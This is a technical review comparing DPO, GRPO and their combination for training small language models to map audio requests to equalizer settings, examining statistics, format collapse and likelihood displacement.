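People disagree about what such requests mean. In *One Prompt, Many Sounds*, Stylianou, Francombe and colleagues (2026) asked 11 listeners to set the control for 120 requests, each with an audio clip. The listeners chose points close together for some requests, but their choices for others were spread across the square, so a request can have several good answers.

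The later study had far more data, about 90,000 listener reactions, or roughly 3,000 per request. The listeners heard settings from four sources: a language model with an expert's list of mappings (such as "warm" to [0, −6]), two systems that drew on the 11 listeners' choices, and a program that picked points at random. For each setting, they judged whether the sound satisfied the request.

### A reward surface made from choices

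Counting approvals alone would give a misleading reward, because the four sources did not offer all settings equally often. Suppose listeners accepted a common setting 500 of the 1,000 times it was offered, and a rare setting 80 of the 100 times it was offered. The common setting would get the higher reward even though listeners were more likely to accept the rare one.

Stylianou and colleagues therefore divided the density of accepted settings by the density of offered settings:

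$$S(x)=\frac{\hat f_{\mathrm{pref}}(x)}{\hat f_{\mathrm{total}}(x)+\epsilon}$$

Here x is a point on the square and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio is proportional to the probability that a listener accepts x. In the example, the ratio is 0.95 for the common setting and 1.52 for the rare one. The second is 1.6 times the first, just as 80% is 1.6 times 50%.

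The recorded settings do not cover every point, so the researchers estimated both densities with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped bump on each setting and adds up the bumps. Near the edge of the square, part of each bump falls outside, which would make extreme settings such as maximum bass look rarer than they are, so the researchers mirrored the data into the eight surrounding squares. They also made the bumps a quarter as wide as a standard formula, Scott's rule, recommends. In one example, much narrower bumps turned isolated reactions into spikes, and the full recommended width merged separate preferences into one broad hill.

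They then rescaled the ratios for all requests together, so that the highest became 1 and the lowest became −1. A malformed answer also gets −1. The rescaling doesn't change how GRPO compares valid answers with each other, but it determines how far below them a malformed answer scores.

The resulting reward surface is a smoothed table of human votes. It is least reliable where the four sources offered few settings, because a few generous listeners can create a peak there. It also doesn't vary with what is playing, though Stylianou and colleagues acknowledge that "warm" may call for different settings for a podcast and for techno.

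### The three ways of training

The researchers trained two small open models, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They used about 80% of the requests for training, 10% for validation and the remaining 10% for testing. The test requests all concerned the clarity of voices, a theme the researchers kept out of training.

The researchers used the surface to assign a reward to each rollout in GRPO and to build preference pairs for DPO. For the pairs, the untrained model wrote answers to each request. The researchers put answers with a reward above 0.8 in a preferred pool and those below −0.2, including malformed ones, in a dispreferred pool. They also searched the surface for its ten highest peaks and added any that the model had missed to the preferred pool, a step they call peak injection. "Preferred" here means higher on the surface, since no listener compared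 the two answers directly.

The combined method began with GRPO. The researchers then built new pairs in the same way from the GRPO model's answers and trained that model further with DPO, using the GRPO model as the reference model.

Peak injection puts the coordinates of the best points into the DPO pairs, whereas GRPO alone learns the reward only at points it happens to try. This extra information may explain part of the combined method's success, but not why plain DPO did worse than GRPO, since plain DPO had it too.

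The main score, greedy mean relative reward, is the reward for the model's most likely answer, rescaled so that the best point for that request counts as 1 and the worst as 0. Malformed answers also count as 0.

### What happened at different values of β

The researchers trained both models at four values of β. Each cell gives the score on the test requests, followed by the share of valid answers.

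| β | DPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 (0%) | 0.44 (100%) | 0.00 (0%) | 0.52 (100%) |
| 0.1 | 0.31 (47%) | 0.49 (100%) | 0.00 (0%) | 0.53 (100%) |
| 0.5 | 0.33 (81%) | 0.52 (100%) | 0.32 (69%) | 0.53 (100%) |
| 1.0 | 0.30 (98%) | 0.50 (94%) | 0.07 (10%) | 0.51 (100%) |

GRPO's worst score, 0.44, was well above DPO's best, 0.33. Stylianou and colleagues attribute DPO's failures to offline training. DPO compares only the answers in its pairs, so the model can become more likely to produce malformed answers that the pairs do not contain, especially when β is low. GRPO samples such answers during training and penalizes them immediately.

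That explanation may be correct, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Checking the published figures reveals the following problems, which Stylianou and colleagues do not raise.

At β = 0 the DPO loss has no gradient, so training cannot change the model. The 0% in that row is therefore not evidence that DPO training made a model lose its format. If the software computed the standard loss, 0% is the untrained model's rate.

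Stylianou and colleagues do not report how often the untrained models gave valid answers to the minimal prompt used in training. They report 54% for the smaller untrained model and 100% for the larger, but those models had a long prompt with the expert's list of mappings, while the trained models had the minimal one. If the untrained models were close to 0% with the minimal prompt, DPO at β = 0.5 taught them the format, raising valid answers to 81% and 69%, and "format collapse" would be the wrong description. If they were much higher, something other than the DPO loss must have damaged the models at β = 0.

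The valid share rises steadily with β for the smaller model, as the researchers' explanation predicts, but for the larger one it rises to 69% and then drops to 10% at β = 1, where DPO keeps the policy closest to the reference model. Stylianou and colleagues suggest that a very large β can stop a model from following a strict structure. That would make sense if the reference model was bad at the format.

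Results from another task also suggest that DPO with a low β does not always destroy formatting. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO at β = 0.1, the setting at which the equalizer model gave no valid answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 31% to 49% with a scorer that accepts only the expected format. Li used a fifth of the equalizer study's learning rate and included eight worked examples in the test prompts that showed the format. Either difference could explain why Li's model kept its format.

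### Separating format from preference

A malformed answer scores 0, so the main score depends on both whether the model writes a valid pair and whether it chooses a setting people like. Dividing the score by the share of valid answers gives the average for valid answers only. This average changes how the DPO results look, but Stylianou and colleagues do not calculate it.

The smaller DPO model's valid answers average 0.66 at β = 0.1, 0.41 at β = 0.5 and 0.31 at β = 1. The corresponding GRPO averages are 0.49, 0.52 and 0.53. At β = 0.1, more than half of the DPO model's answers were invalid, but the rest chose better settings than GRPO did. Raising β improved the DPO model's formatting but worsened its choice of settings. A developer who could guarantee valid output another way, such as by blocking every token that would break the format, might choose DPO at β = 0.1.

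These figures are rough. A model may give valid answers mainly to the easier requests, which would inflate its average. The published standard deviations are also hard to reconcile with the definition of the score. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter combined model with groups of 4 has a score of 0.56, a valid share of 78% and a standard deviation of 0.18. If 22% of the answers score 0 and the overall mean is 0.56, the standard deviation must be at least 0.30. The valid share or the standard deviation may therefore cover a different set of answers from the score. If the valid share does, the division is only approximate.

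Mathematics scores also mix format with ability. Li found that an untrained model with 3 billion parameters got 10.7% of answers correct under the strict scorer but 62.9% under a flexible one that looks for the answer elsewhere in the text. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a model that reasoned in Greek, as intended, but left out the line with its final answer 70% of the time. After training to repair the format, the failure rate was still 26%. Accuracy alone would make both models look much worse at reasoning than they are.

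### Results for GRPO followed by DPO

The combined method produced the best score in the study, 0.60, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and groups of 16. All the model's answers were valid. GRPO alone scored 0.52. Four further training runs of the combined method with different seeds scored 0.60, 0.58, 0.56 and 0.58, an average of 0.58. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.56 with the expert's list of mappings in its prompt.

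Stylianou and colleagues tried five group sizes on each of the two models, with β = 0.5 for GRPO and β = 1 for DPO. The last two columns are new calculations from their figures.

| Model | Group size | GRPO | GRPO then DPO | GRPO, valid only | GRPO then DPO, valid only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2 | 0.47 (81%) | 0.44 (88%) | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.5B | 4 | 0.50 (93%) | 0.56 (73%) | 0.54 | 0.77 |
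| 0.5B | 8 | 0.53 (100%) | 0.48 (100%) | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 0.5B | 16 | 0.51 (100%) | 0.49 (74%) | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 0.5B | 32 | 0.48 (96%) | 0.56 (97%) | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 1.5B | 2 | 0.50 (100%) | 0.27 (100%) | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1.5B | 4 | 0.51 (100%) | 0.56 (78%) | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 1.5B | 8 | 0.51 (100%) | 0.40 (100%) | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 1.5B | 16 | 0.52 (100%) | 0.60 (100%) | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 1.5B | 32 | 0.52 (100%) | 0.48 (100%) | 0.52 | 0.48 |

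Adding DPO raised the score in four of the ten configurations and lowered it in six, and the average fell from 0.51 to 0.48. Among valid answers only, DPO raised the score in five configurations and lowered it in five, and the average rose from 0.52 to 0.55. With groups of 4, the larger combined model scored 0.72 on its valid answers (0.56/0.78), higher than the 0.60 of the study's best model. So in some runs DPO improved the choice of settings but damaged the format. In others, such as the larger model with groups of 2, the format stayed perfect but the choices got much worse.

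On the larger model, GRPO alone scored between 0.50 and 0.52 across group sizes. The combined method scored 0.27, 0.56, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.48 as the group size doubled, a pattern that group size doesn't obviously explain. Stylianou and colleagues interpret the fluctuation as sensitivity to settings, not instability in the algorithm, and cite the four extra runs. Those runs show that the result with groups of 16 is repeatable, but the researchers did not repeat the other configurations, so 0.27 and 0.40 could be typical of their settings or just unlucky runs.

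The score of 0.60 is also the best of ten on the test requests themselves. Stylianou and colleagues set aside a validation set, but the tables from which they take their best settings report test scores. The extra runs partly address this, because a lucky result would not normally recur four times. But those runs used the same test requests, which all concern vocal clarity, so the best setting might not suit other themes.

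It is also unclear what the DPO stage contributed, because it provided a contrastive loss, extra training and the coordinates of the peaks all at once. The researchers fine-tuned an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model on the peaks alone, without DPO, and it scored only 0.45. But they did not fine-tune a GRPO model on the peaks, which would have shown whether the DPO loss added anything beyond them.

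### The listening test

The main score comes from the same kind of surface that supplied the training reward. The test requests were new, but any flaw in how the researchers built the surface would affect both training and testing. A model might learn to aim for peaks that are partly noise, then score well for hitting similar peaks on the test requests. Asking people to listen avoids this problem, and Stylianou and colleagues did so for their best combined model.

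The researchers first asked 12 people to request any change they wanted to an audio clip, without telling them that the system was an equalizer. They removed requests that no equalizer could meet, such as taking out an instrument, and kept 30. Eleven of the 12 then returned to rate the results from the combined model and GPT-4o mini on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which. The combined model averaged 3.04 and GPT-4o mini averaged 2.92.

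In 77.9% of the 330 comparisons, the combined model did at least as well as GPT-4o mini, and in 72.1% GPT-4o mini did at least as well as the combined model. Both percentages include ties, so half of the comparisons must have been ties, while the combined model won 28% and GPT-4o mini won 22%.

The researchers used a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates a separate baseline for each listener and each request, because some listeners are stricter than others and some requests are harder. The estimated difference was 0.115 points (standard error 0.069, p = 0.095), which is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

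A small or noisy test can easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant result does not show that two systems are equally good. Stylianou and colleagues therefore also ran an equivalence test. They first set 0.25 points as the largest difference too small to matter. The systems would count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely between −0.25 and 0.25. The interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the systems met this criterion.

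The test would have failed with a margin of 0.2 points, because the combined model might be better by slightly more than that. The regression assumes that the difference between the systems is the same for every listener and every request. If some of the 11 listeners consistently preferred one system's style, the true uncertainty would be larger.

Li compared 19 variants of DPO with the original on GSM8K, training each method five times, and found none significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. One variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher than the original on average. Its p-value of 0.013 would normally count as significant, but with 19 comparisons Li required a value below 0.0026. Li concludes that developers can safely use the original DPO. However, five runs per method are too few to rule out a gain of several points, and Li ran no equivalence test, so the data show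 only that no variant has proved better.

The listening test is good evidence that a model with 1.5 billion parameters can match GPT-4o mini at this task. It cannot show whether adding DPO to GRPO makes the sound better to listeners, because the researchers did not include GRPO alone. They also did not include the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model with the expert's list, which scored 0.49 on the surface.

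### How much of a difference could be luck?

Two training runs with identical settings usually produce different models. The random seed sets the order of the data and, in GRPO, also affects which rollouts the policy samples. Evaluation adds more randomness if the model samples its answers. The studies below all measure correct answers, not preferences, but the same kinds of randomness affect preference training.

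Evaluation alone can produce large differences in scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine reasoning models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the most variation on small tests. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Running the same model on different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points. The paper recommends at least ten runs on tests of this size. Stylianou and colleagues avoided most of this variation by always taking the model's most likely answer.

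Repeating the evaluation does not measure chance variation between training runs, though. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026), which compares versions of GRPO for models that process images, points out that significance tests on single training runs compare specific saved models, not the range of models a method might produce. Likewise, adding more listeners to the listening test would make the result for that one combined model more certain, but would not show how a model from another training run would sound.

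The amount of training variation differs between studies:

- *Bringing Value Models Back:* three GRPO runs on mathematics averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026). On AIME 2024 alone, they ranged from 24.2% to 26.5%.
- *Correctness vs Efficiency:* for models that learned to write code, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion.
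- *SD-Search:* over five runs, two reinforcement learning methods for answering questions with a search tool each had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and a model fine-tuned on examples had 0.7, according to *SD-Search* (2026).
- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language:* three runs of one recipe on a 35-billion-parameter model differed by more than any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tested.

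In the Greek study, the reasoning was entirely in Greek in all three runs, but other results varied widely. A single run may therefore be enough for some measures but far from enough for others. In the equalizer study, GRPO's format on the larger model was near-perfect at every β and every group size, so luck is an unlikely explanation. DPO's drop from 69% to 10% between two values of β is much harder to trust without repeat runs.

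Li also found that a software fault can hide this variation. Three DPO runs with different seeds all scored exactly 51.18% because the program that ordered the training data ignored the seed. After a fix, three runs with different seeds averaged 49.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

For the best equalizer configuration, the combined method's gain over GRPO alone is probably not luck, at least as measured on the reward surface. The four extra combined runs average 0.06 above GRPO alone, with a standard deviation of 0.016. The researchers trained GRPO only once at that group size, but its scores at the other group sizes are very close.

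### Were both methods given a fair chance?

A new method can beat an old one because the old one was set up badly. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) examined methods that mix fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning, with correctness in mathematics as the signal. Several papers had reported that these methods beat the ordinary sequence of fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning afterwards.

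Limozin and colleagues found two software bugs that had weakened the ordinary method in those papers. The more serious one discarded all but the first part of each training batch during fine-tuning, losing most of the data. The mixed methods ran on other software, so it did not affect them. Fixing both bugs raised the fine-tuned model's average from 48.3% to 54.0%. Another paper used poor settings, including a learning rate ten times lower. Better settings reduced the new method's lead over fine-tuning from 7.6 points to 2.1. With a corrected first stage, fine-tuning followed by GRPO averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2% for the best published mixed method.

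The starting model also needs a fair test. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most had reported much lower scores for the starting model than its developers or standardized evaluations had. Some trained models even scored below those reference scores for their starting models. Different test setups may account for some of this gap, but it is impossible to tell how much the training achieved unless the starting model is tested with the same prompt and scorer. The equalizer study has this problem with its minimal prompt.

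Stylianou and colleagues gave DPO and GRPO the same four values of β, but β works differently in each method, so matching the values does not make the comparison even. They also tried five group sizes for GRPO, a setting that DPO does not have. They list only one learning rate for each method. DPO is often sensitive to the learning rate, and a lower one might have preserved the format.

GRPO also had far more computing time, taking about six hours to train one model, compared with one hour for DPO on the same type of graphics processor. Both ran for 1,000 steps, but GRPO used batches of 128 and DPO used batches of 12. In six hours, a developer could train six DPO models with different settings and keep the one that performed best on a validation set. The combined method took about seven hours in total, so a matched comparison would give GRPO alone a seventh hour. Limozin and colleagues compared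 methods by number of calculations as well as accuracy, and found that fine-tuning followed by just 50 steps of GRPO beat the mixed methods on mathematics with fewer calculations.

*Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) compared GRPO with a new method, CompPO, under more closely matched conditions. It trained models five times with each method on equal budgets, and tried several learning rates and KL settings for both. CompPO ended with an average accuracy of 61.4% and GRPO with 53.8%, and the worst CompPO run beat the best GRPO run. Luck or poor tuning of GRPO is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

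Even a careful comparison may not carry over to other tasks or model sizes. In Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO beat DPO by 58.0% to 49.1% on GSM8K, with three runs of each. Li considers this partial evidence against Wu and colleagues' claim that GRPO is secretly DPO, though the two methods also trained on different answers. On MATH, which has harder problems, the two methods scored 26.6% and 26.5%. Li did not run GRPO on the larger models. Among the offline methods, SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, was the worst at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. The equalizer study tested models only up to 1.5 billion parameters, so its ranking may not hold for larger ones.

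### A checklist for comparing training methods

The equalizer study meets some of the conditions for a fair comparison of DPO, GRPO and their combination.

| Condition | In the equalizer study |
|---|---|
| Same starting model, tested before training with the same prompt | Same models, but no test of them with the minimal prompt |
| Same data and information | Same surface, but only the DPO stages received its peaks |
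| Tuned settings for each method | Four values of β each, but one learning rate each |
| Matched computing time | About one hour for DPO, six for GRPO and seven for both |
| Several seeds for every method | Extra seeds only for the best combined model |
| A final measure that nobody trained on | Listeners rated the combined model, but not DPO or GRPO alone |

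## Why can training make a model lose its output format?

Stylianou and colleagues call their DPO models' failures "format collapse", but a model can produce few valid answers after training for several reasons, each with its own remedy.

A model may never learn the format. If it writes a valid coordinate pair 5% of the time both before and after training, the training did not improve its formatting. A model may also lose a format it had, for example by dropping from 95% valid outputs to 5%. Or it may settle on one of several valid styles, such as solving every math problem in Python code when it used to mix code and prose. The code-only answers would all still pass a format check.

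To tell these cases apart, a developer has to count how often each valid style appears in the model's responses to the training prompt, both before and during training. The equalizer study reports no such count for the untrained models, but they must have written valid pairs at least occasionally, because GRPO learned the format at β = 0. If they had never written one, every rollout would have scored −1 and GRPO would have had nothing to learn from.

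### How the DPO loss can fall while the answers get worse

Suppose a prompt has a chosen answer with reward 1, a rejected answer with reward 0, and a malformed answer with reward −1 that is not in the preference pair. The table shows the policy before training and two policies that training could produce.

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Malformed | DPO loss (β = 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
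| Before training | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Mostly malformed | 30% | 5% | 65% | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| Mostly chosen | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.15 | 0.69 |

With β at 1, an answer's implicit reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. In the mostly malformed policy, this is log(30/45), or −0.41, for the chosen answer and log(5/45), or −2.20, for the rejected one. The chosen answer's reward is 1.79 higher, so the loss is −log σ(1.79), or 0.15. The loss has fallen substantially even though the chosen answer has lost a third of its probability and most answers are now malformed.

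The mostly chosen policy has the same loss, because the loss in this example depends only on the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's, which is 6 to 1 in both trained policies.

Their expected rewards do differ, and online sampling would reveal the difference. Even before training, a group of 16 rollouts has an 81% chance of including at least one malformed answer, so GRPO would penalize such answers from the start.

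The example shows an outcome that the DPO loss allows, but training may not produce it. If each answer had its own parameter, DPO would raise the probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one, and the malformed answer would not become more likely. In a language model, all answers depend on the same parameters, so an update based on two answers also changes the probabilities of other answers, including malformed ones.

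### Why the preferred answer can lose probability

Several research groups had noticed likelihood displacement before Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named it and gave the first systematic account.

Their simplest experiment asked models whether they agreed with a statement. The researchers chose the preferred one-word answer themselves rather than collecting human judgments. They fine-tuned three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the preferred words, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt. Averaged over ten runs, the largest fall in the preferred word's probability ranged from 0.21 to 0.96, depending on the model and the pair of words. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03.

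Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how models represent tokens. It appeared with one prompt and one-token answers, so conflict between training examples or between the tokens of a long answer could not have caused it. Each token has a vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. A DPO update pushes the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's.

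A toy example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each token has one number that measures how affirmative it is, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes the internal state by −1 − (−2) = 1. This changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +1. "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" rises relative to both. Something similar happened in OLMo-1B, where the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

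Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They count a shift from "Yes" to "yes" as benign because the meaning is the same. But a program that accepts only "Yes" would reject "yes", so displacement they call benign can still break an output format.

For longer answers, they derived a similarity score, CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity):

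$$\mathrm{CHES}(y^+,y^-)=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred and dispreferred answers. The researchers sorted pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labeled preferences, by this score and ran DPO on subsets of 512 pairs. Preferred answers lost more probability in subsets with higher scores, and became more likely in low-scoring subsets. The degree of surface difference between the two texts did not predict displacement.

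Displacement can also weaken the behavior that training is meant to teach. To teach models to refuse unsafe requests, Razin and colleagues sampled two answers per request from each model. A judge model labeled refusals as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. DPO then reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. Each model was trained on its own answers, so using them does not prevent displacement if the pairs stay fixed.

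Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* that the lost probability goes mainly to whichever answer was already the most likely. They tested this with the question "11 × 12 = ?", using training pairs that preferred correct answers to wrong ones. DPO raised the probability of the five correct answers in the pairs and lowered that of the five wrong ones, but it also raised the probability of the model's most likely answer, which the researchers had left out of the pairs. This cannot be a general rule, because in Razin and colleagues' experiments the preferred word started as the most likely answer and still lost probability. Where it does hold, DPO could make a model that usually replies in ordinary conversation even more likely to do so.

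Another weakness of DPO is that it has no direct control over how an answer begins when both answers in a pair are in a valid format. For example, [1.5, −3.2] and [4.0, 2.1] both begin with a bracket. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the bracket contributes the same amount to both and cancels out of the loss. The probability of starting with a bracket could therefore fall from 90% to 10% without changing the loss.

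Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that such failures come partly from DPO's loss, and not only from its fixed dataset, which many researchers blame. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs and tracked the total probability of the two answers in each pair. This total fell under DPO but stayed high when they trained on the same data with a modified loss, so the data cannot be the only cause.

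They say this happens because the logarithm makes it too easy to reduce the loss by lowering the rejected answer's probability. In the example above, where the policy's outputs are mostly malformed, cutting that probability from 5% to 4% increases the chosen answer's lead by 0.22, while raising the chosen answer's probability from 30% to 31% increases it by only 0.03.

The total may fall because probability moves to reworded versions of good answers, so a drop does not prove that answers are becoming malformed. Training 100 times on a small dataset is also unusually aggressive. Still, the experiment shows that the choice of loss matters even when the data stay the same.

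### Remedies for DPO

Supervised fine-tuning on correctly formatted examples can teach a model a format it has never learned, but it does not prevent later displacement. In Razin and colleagues' one-word experiment, displacement occurred even after an epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred words.

Other remedies change the DPO loss:

- **DPO+NLL** adds a likelihood term, α times the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer.
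- **DPOP** adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.
- **DPO-Shift**, from Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor below 1.
- **Bounded DPO**, from Cho and colleagues, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer with a weighted average of the policy's and the reference model's. Pushing the rejected answer toward zero then has a limited payoff.

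The table shows each loss applied to the same example, with β = 1 and illustrative settings. The column headings give the percentages of chosen, rejected and malformed answers.

| Loss | 45/45/10 (start) | 30/5/65 | 45/5/50 | 78/13/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| DPO+NLL (α = 1) | 1.49 | 1.36 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| DPOP (penalty weight 5) | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| DPO-Shift (factor 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
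| Bounded DPO (equal weights) | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

The policy with 50% malformed answers has the lowest loss under DPO and DPOP. DPOP stops the chosen answer's probability from falling below its starting value, but does not stop the rejected answer's probability from going to malformed answers. The mostly chosen policy has the lowest loss under the other three losses, though only narrowly for DPO-Shift. But all three give the mostly malformed policy a lower loss than the starting policy. None of the five losses directly includes the malformed answer's probability.

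The likelihood term has had mixed results. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, it prevented the fall in refusal rates, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusals more. Cho and colleagues point out that with common settings (β = 0.1 and α = 1), the likelihood term pushes up the chosen answer's probability at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does. In their 100-epoch run, it drove the probability of the chosen answers toward 100% and moved the model far from the reference model.

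If there is only one pair and the loss falls at every step, bounded DPO guarantees that the chosen answer's probability never drops below a fixed fraction of its starting value. With equal weights, that fraction is one half, so the chosen answer in the example could still fall to 22.5%, and malformed answers could take much of the rest.

Cho and colleagues also tested their method on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. After training on UltraFeedback, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 27.2 with bounded DPO, 26.5 with DPOP, 26.0 with DPO+NLL and 25.3 with DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 with bounded DPO and 72.7 with DPO. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so gaps of one or two points are weak evidence.

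Yang and colleagues found that shrinking the rejected term in DPO-Shift makes the chosen answer more likely but weakens its separation from the rejected answer. They recommend multiplying the term by a factor close to 1.

Another option is to use malformed answers as the rejected ones. A pair with the chosen answer and a malformed one would have a loss of 0.69 at the start of the example and 2.37 under the mostly malformed policy, so training would counter the shift toward malformed answers. *GEPARD* (2026), which describes a text-to-speech model, uses this approach for runaway output. Fine-tuning on good examples does not penalize such output, so the developers sample from the model, score the results and train with DPO on pairs of good and bad ones. This works only because the model sometimes produces a good output to pair with a bad one.

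DPO often failed in the equalizer study despite such pairs, perhaps because a fixed set of pairs cannot cover every kind of malformed output. Collecting new pairs from the current policy would address this, but training would then no longer be fully offline.

Constrained decoding enforces the format when the model answers. At each step, a program works out which tokens a grammar allows and sets the probability of all others to zero. After "[1.5,", for example, it might allow only a space, a minus sign or a digit. The output always has valid syntax unless the model reaches its length limit before finishing.

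This could make some models usable even though most of their output is malformed. Without its malformed answers, the mostly malformed policy would give the chosen answer 86% of the time (30/35), compared with 50% for the untrained policy. But a grammar doesn't ensure that the content is good. The pair [6, 6] is a valid reply to "make it warmer" even if listeners dislike the sound. Blocking tokens one at a time can also force a model into continuations it considered very unlikely, such as a second coordinate when it would otherwise have stopped after the first.

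Stylianou and colleagues left out constrained decoding so that they could compare only the training methods. Their results therefore don't show whether constrained decoding would have fixed the DPO models.

### When every GRPO rollout is malformed

GRPO can correct malformed answers only if some rollouts in a group score better than others. *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) describes a run in which the scores within groups stopped differing. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents. The model could choose documents to read over up to three turns, and had to put its reasoning, document requests and final answer in the right tags. The reward was the word overlap between its answer and the correct one, or −2 if it broke the format.

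| Training step | Format violations | Answer score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1% | 0.252 |
| 50 | 21.1% | 0.430 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.033 |
| 150 | 100% | 0.000 |
| 200 | 100% | 0.000 |

The model first got better at the format and then lost it completely. At step 100, it still retrieved documents in 96% of attempts but usually left out the final answer. By step 150, it was producing random tokens in several scripts. At step 200, the logged average reward was −2, so every rollout received the same penalty. All advantages were therefore zero, and the model had no reward signal to help it relearn the format.

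Dou used groups of only two rollouts, which made this deadlock more likely. If each rollout breaks the format 90.5% of the time, both rollouts in a pair will break it about 82% of the time. In a group of 16, all of them will break it about 20% of the time.

The deadlock explains why the model did not recover, but not why violations rose from 21% to 90%. At step 50, about a third of pairs would have had one valid and one malformed rollout, where GRPO favors the valid one. Dou suggests the policy drifted because the intermediate turns had no reward of their own. The settings also include an entropy coefficient of 0.01, which usually rewards more random output and could keep affecting training after the advantages reach zero.

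Dou's remedy, CIGPO, adds a reward for each document the model reads, based on how much the document raises the probability of the correct answer under the reference model, so two malformed rollouts can still get different rewards. After 200 steps, the violation rate was 12.3% and the answer score was 0.518. But Dou ran each method once on one dataset and did not test the parts of CIGPO separately. Early runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model were unstable with both methods.

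Partial credit for format is a simpler way to create differences in score. The mathematics reward in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) gives 2.0 points for a correct answer and up to 1.7 for features such as the right tags, a numeric answer and a non-empty reasoning section. Two malformed answers can then score differently if one is closer to the required structure. But a well-formed wrong answer can get 46% of the maximum score.

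Small bonuses and penalties can also have large effects because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) rewarded correct mathematics answers and found that even a tiny length penalty on wrong answers eventually made the model's reasoning too short to be useful.

### Likelihood displacement in GRPO

Likelihood displacement may help explain how a run like Dou's starts to fail. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this displacement in models that GRPO was training to answer questions with a search engine. The training signal was whether the final answer was correct. Even though correct rollouts had positive advantages, their likelihood first stopped rising and then fell.

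In one run, the likelihood of correct answers declined slowly between steps 60 and 120 while the reward kept rising. After about step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large and training collapsed. The reward is therefore a poor early warning for this problem. Tracking the likelihood would have revealed it much sooner.

Deng and colleagues trace the problem to similarities between correct and incorrect rollouts. A model may write a good search query, find the right documents and still give the wrong final answer. Because all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, GRPO penalizes the good query too. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of incorrect rollouts found the same documents as the search in a correct rollout.

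Incorrect rollouts with low likelihood do even more damage, because their tokens produce larger updates. As the model becomes less certain, more of its rollouts have low likelihood, which speeds up the decline. Eventually, the model produces nonsense tokens, much like Dou's model did. The two studies used similar tasks and models from the same family, so displacement is a plausible cause of the rise in violations that Dou observed, although Dou did not measure displacement.

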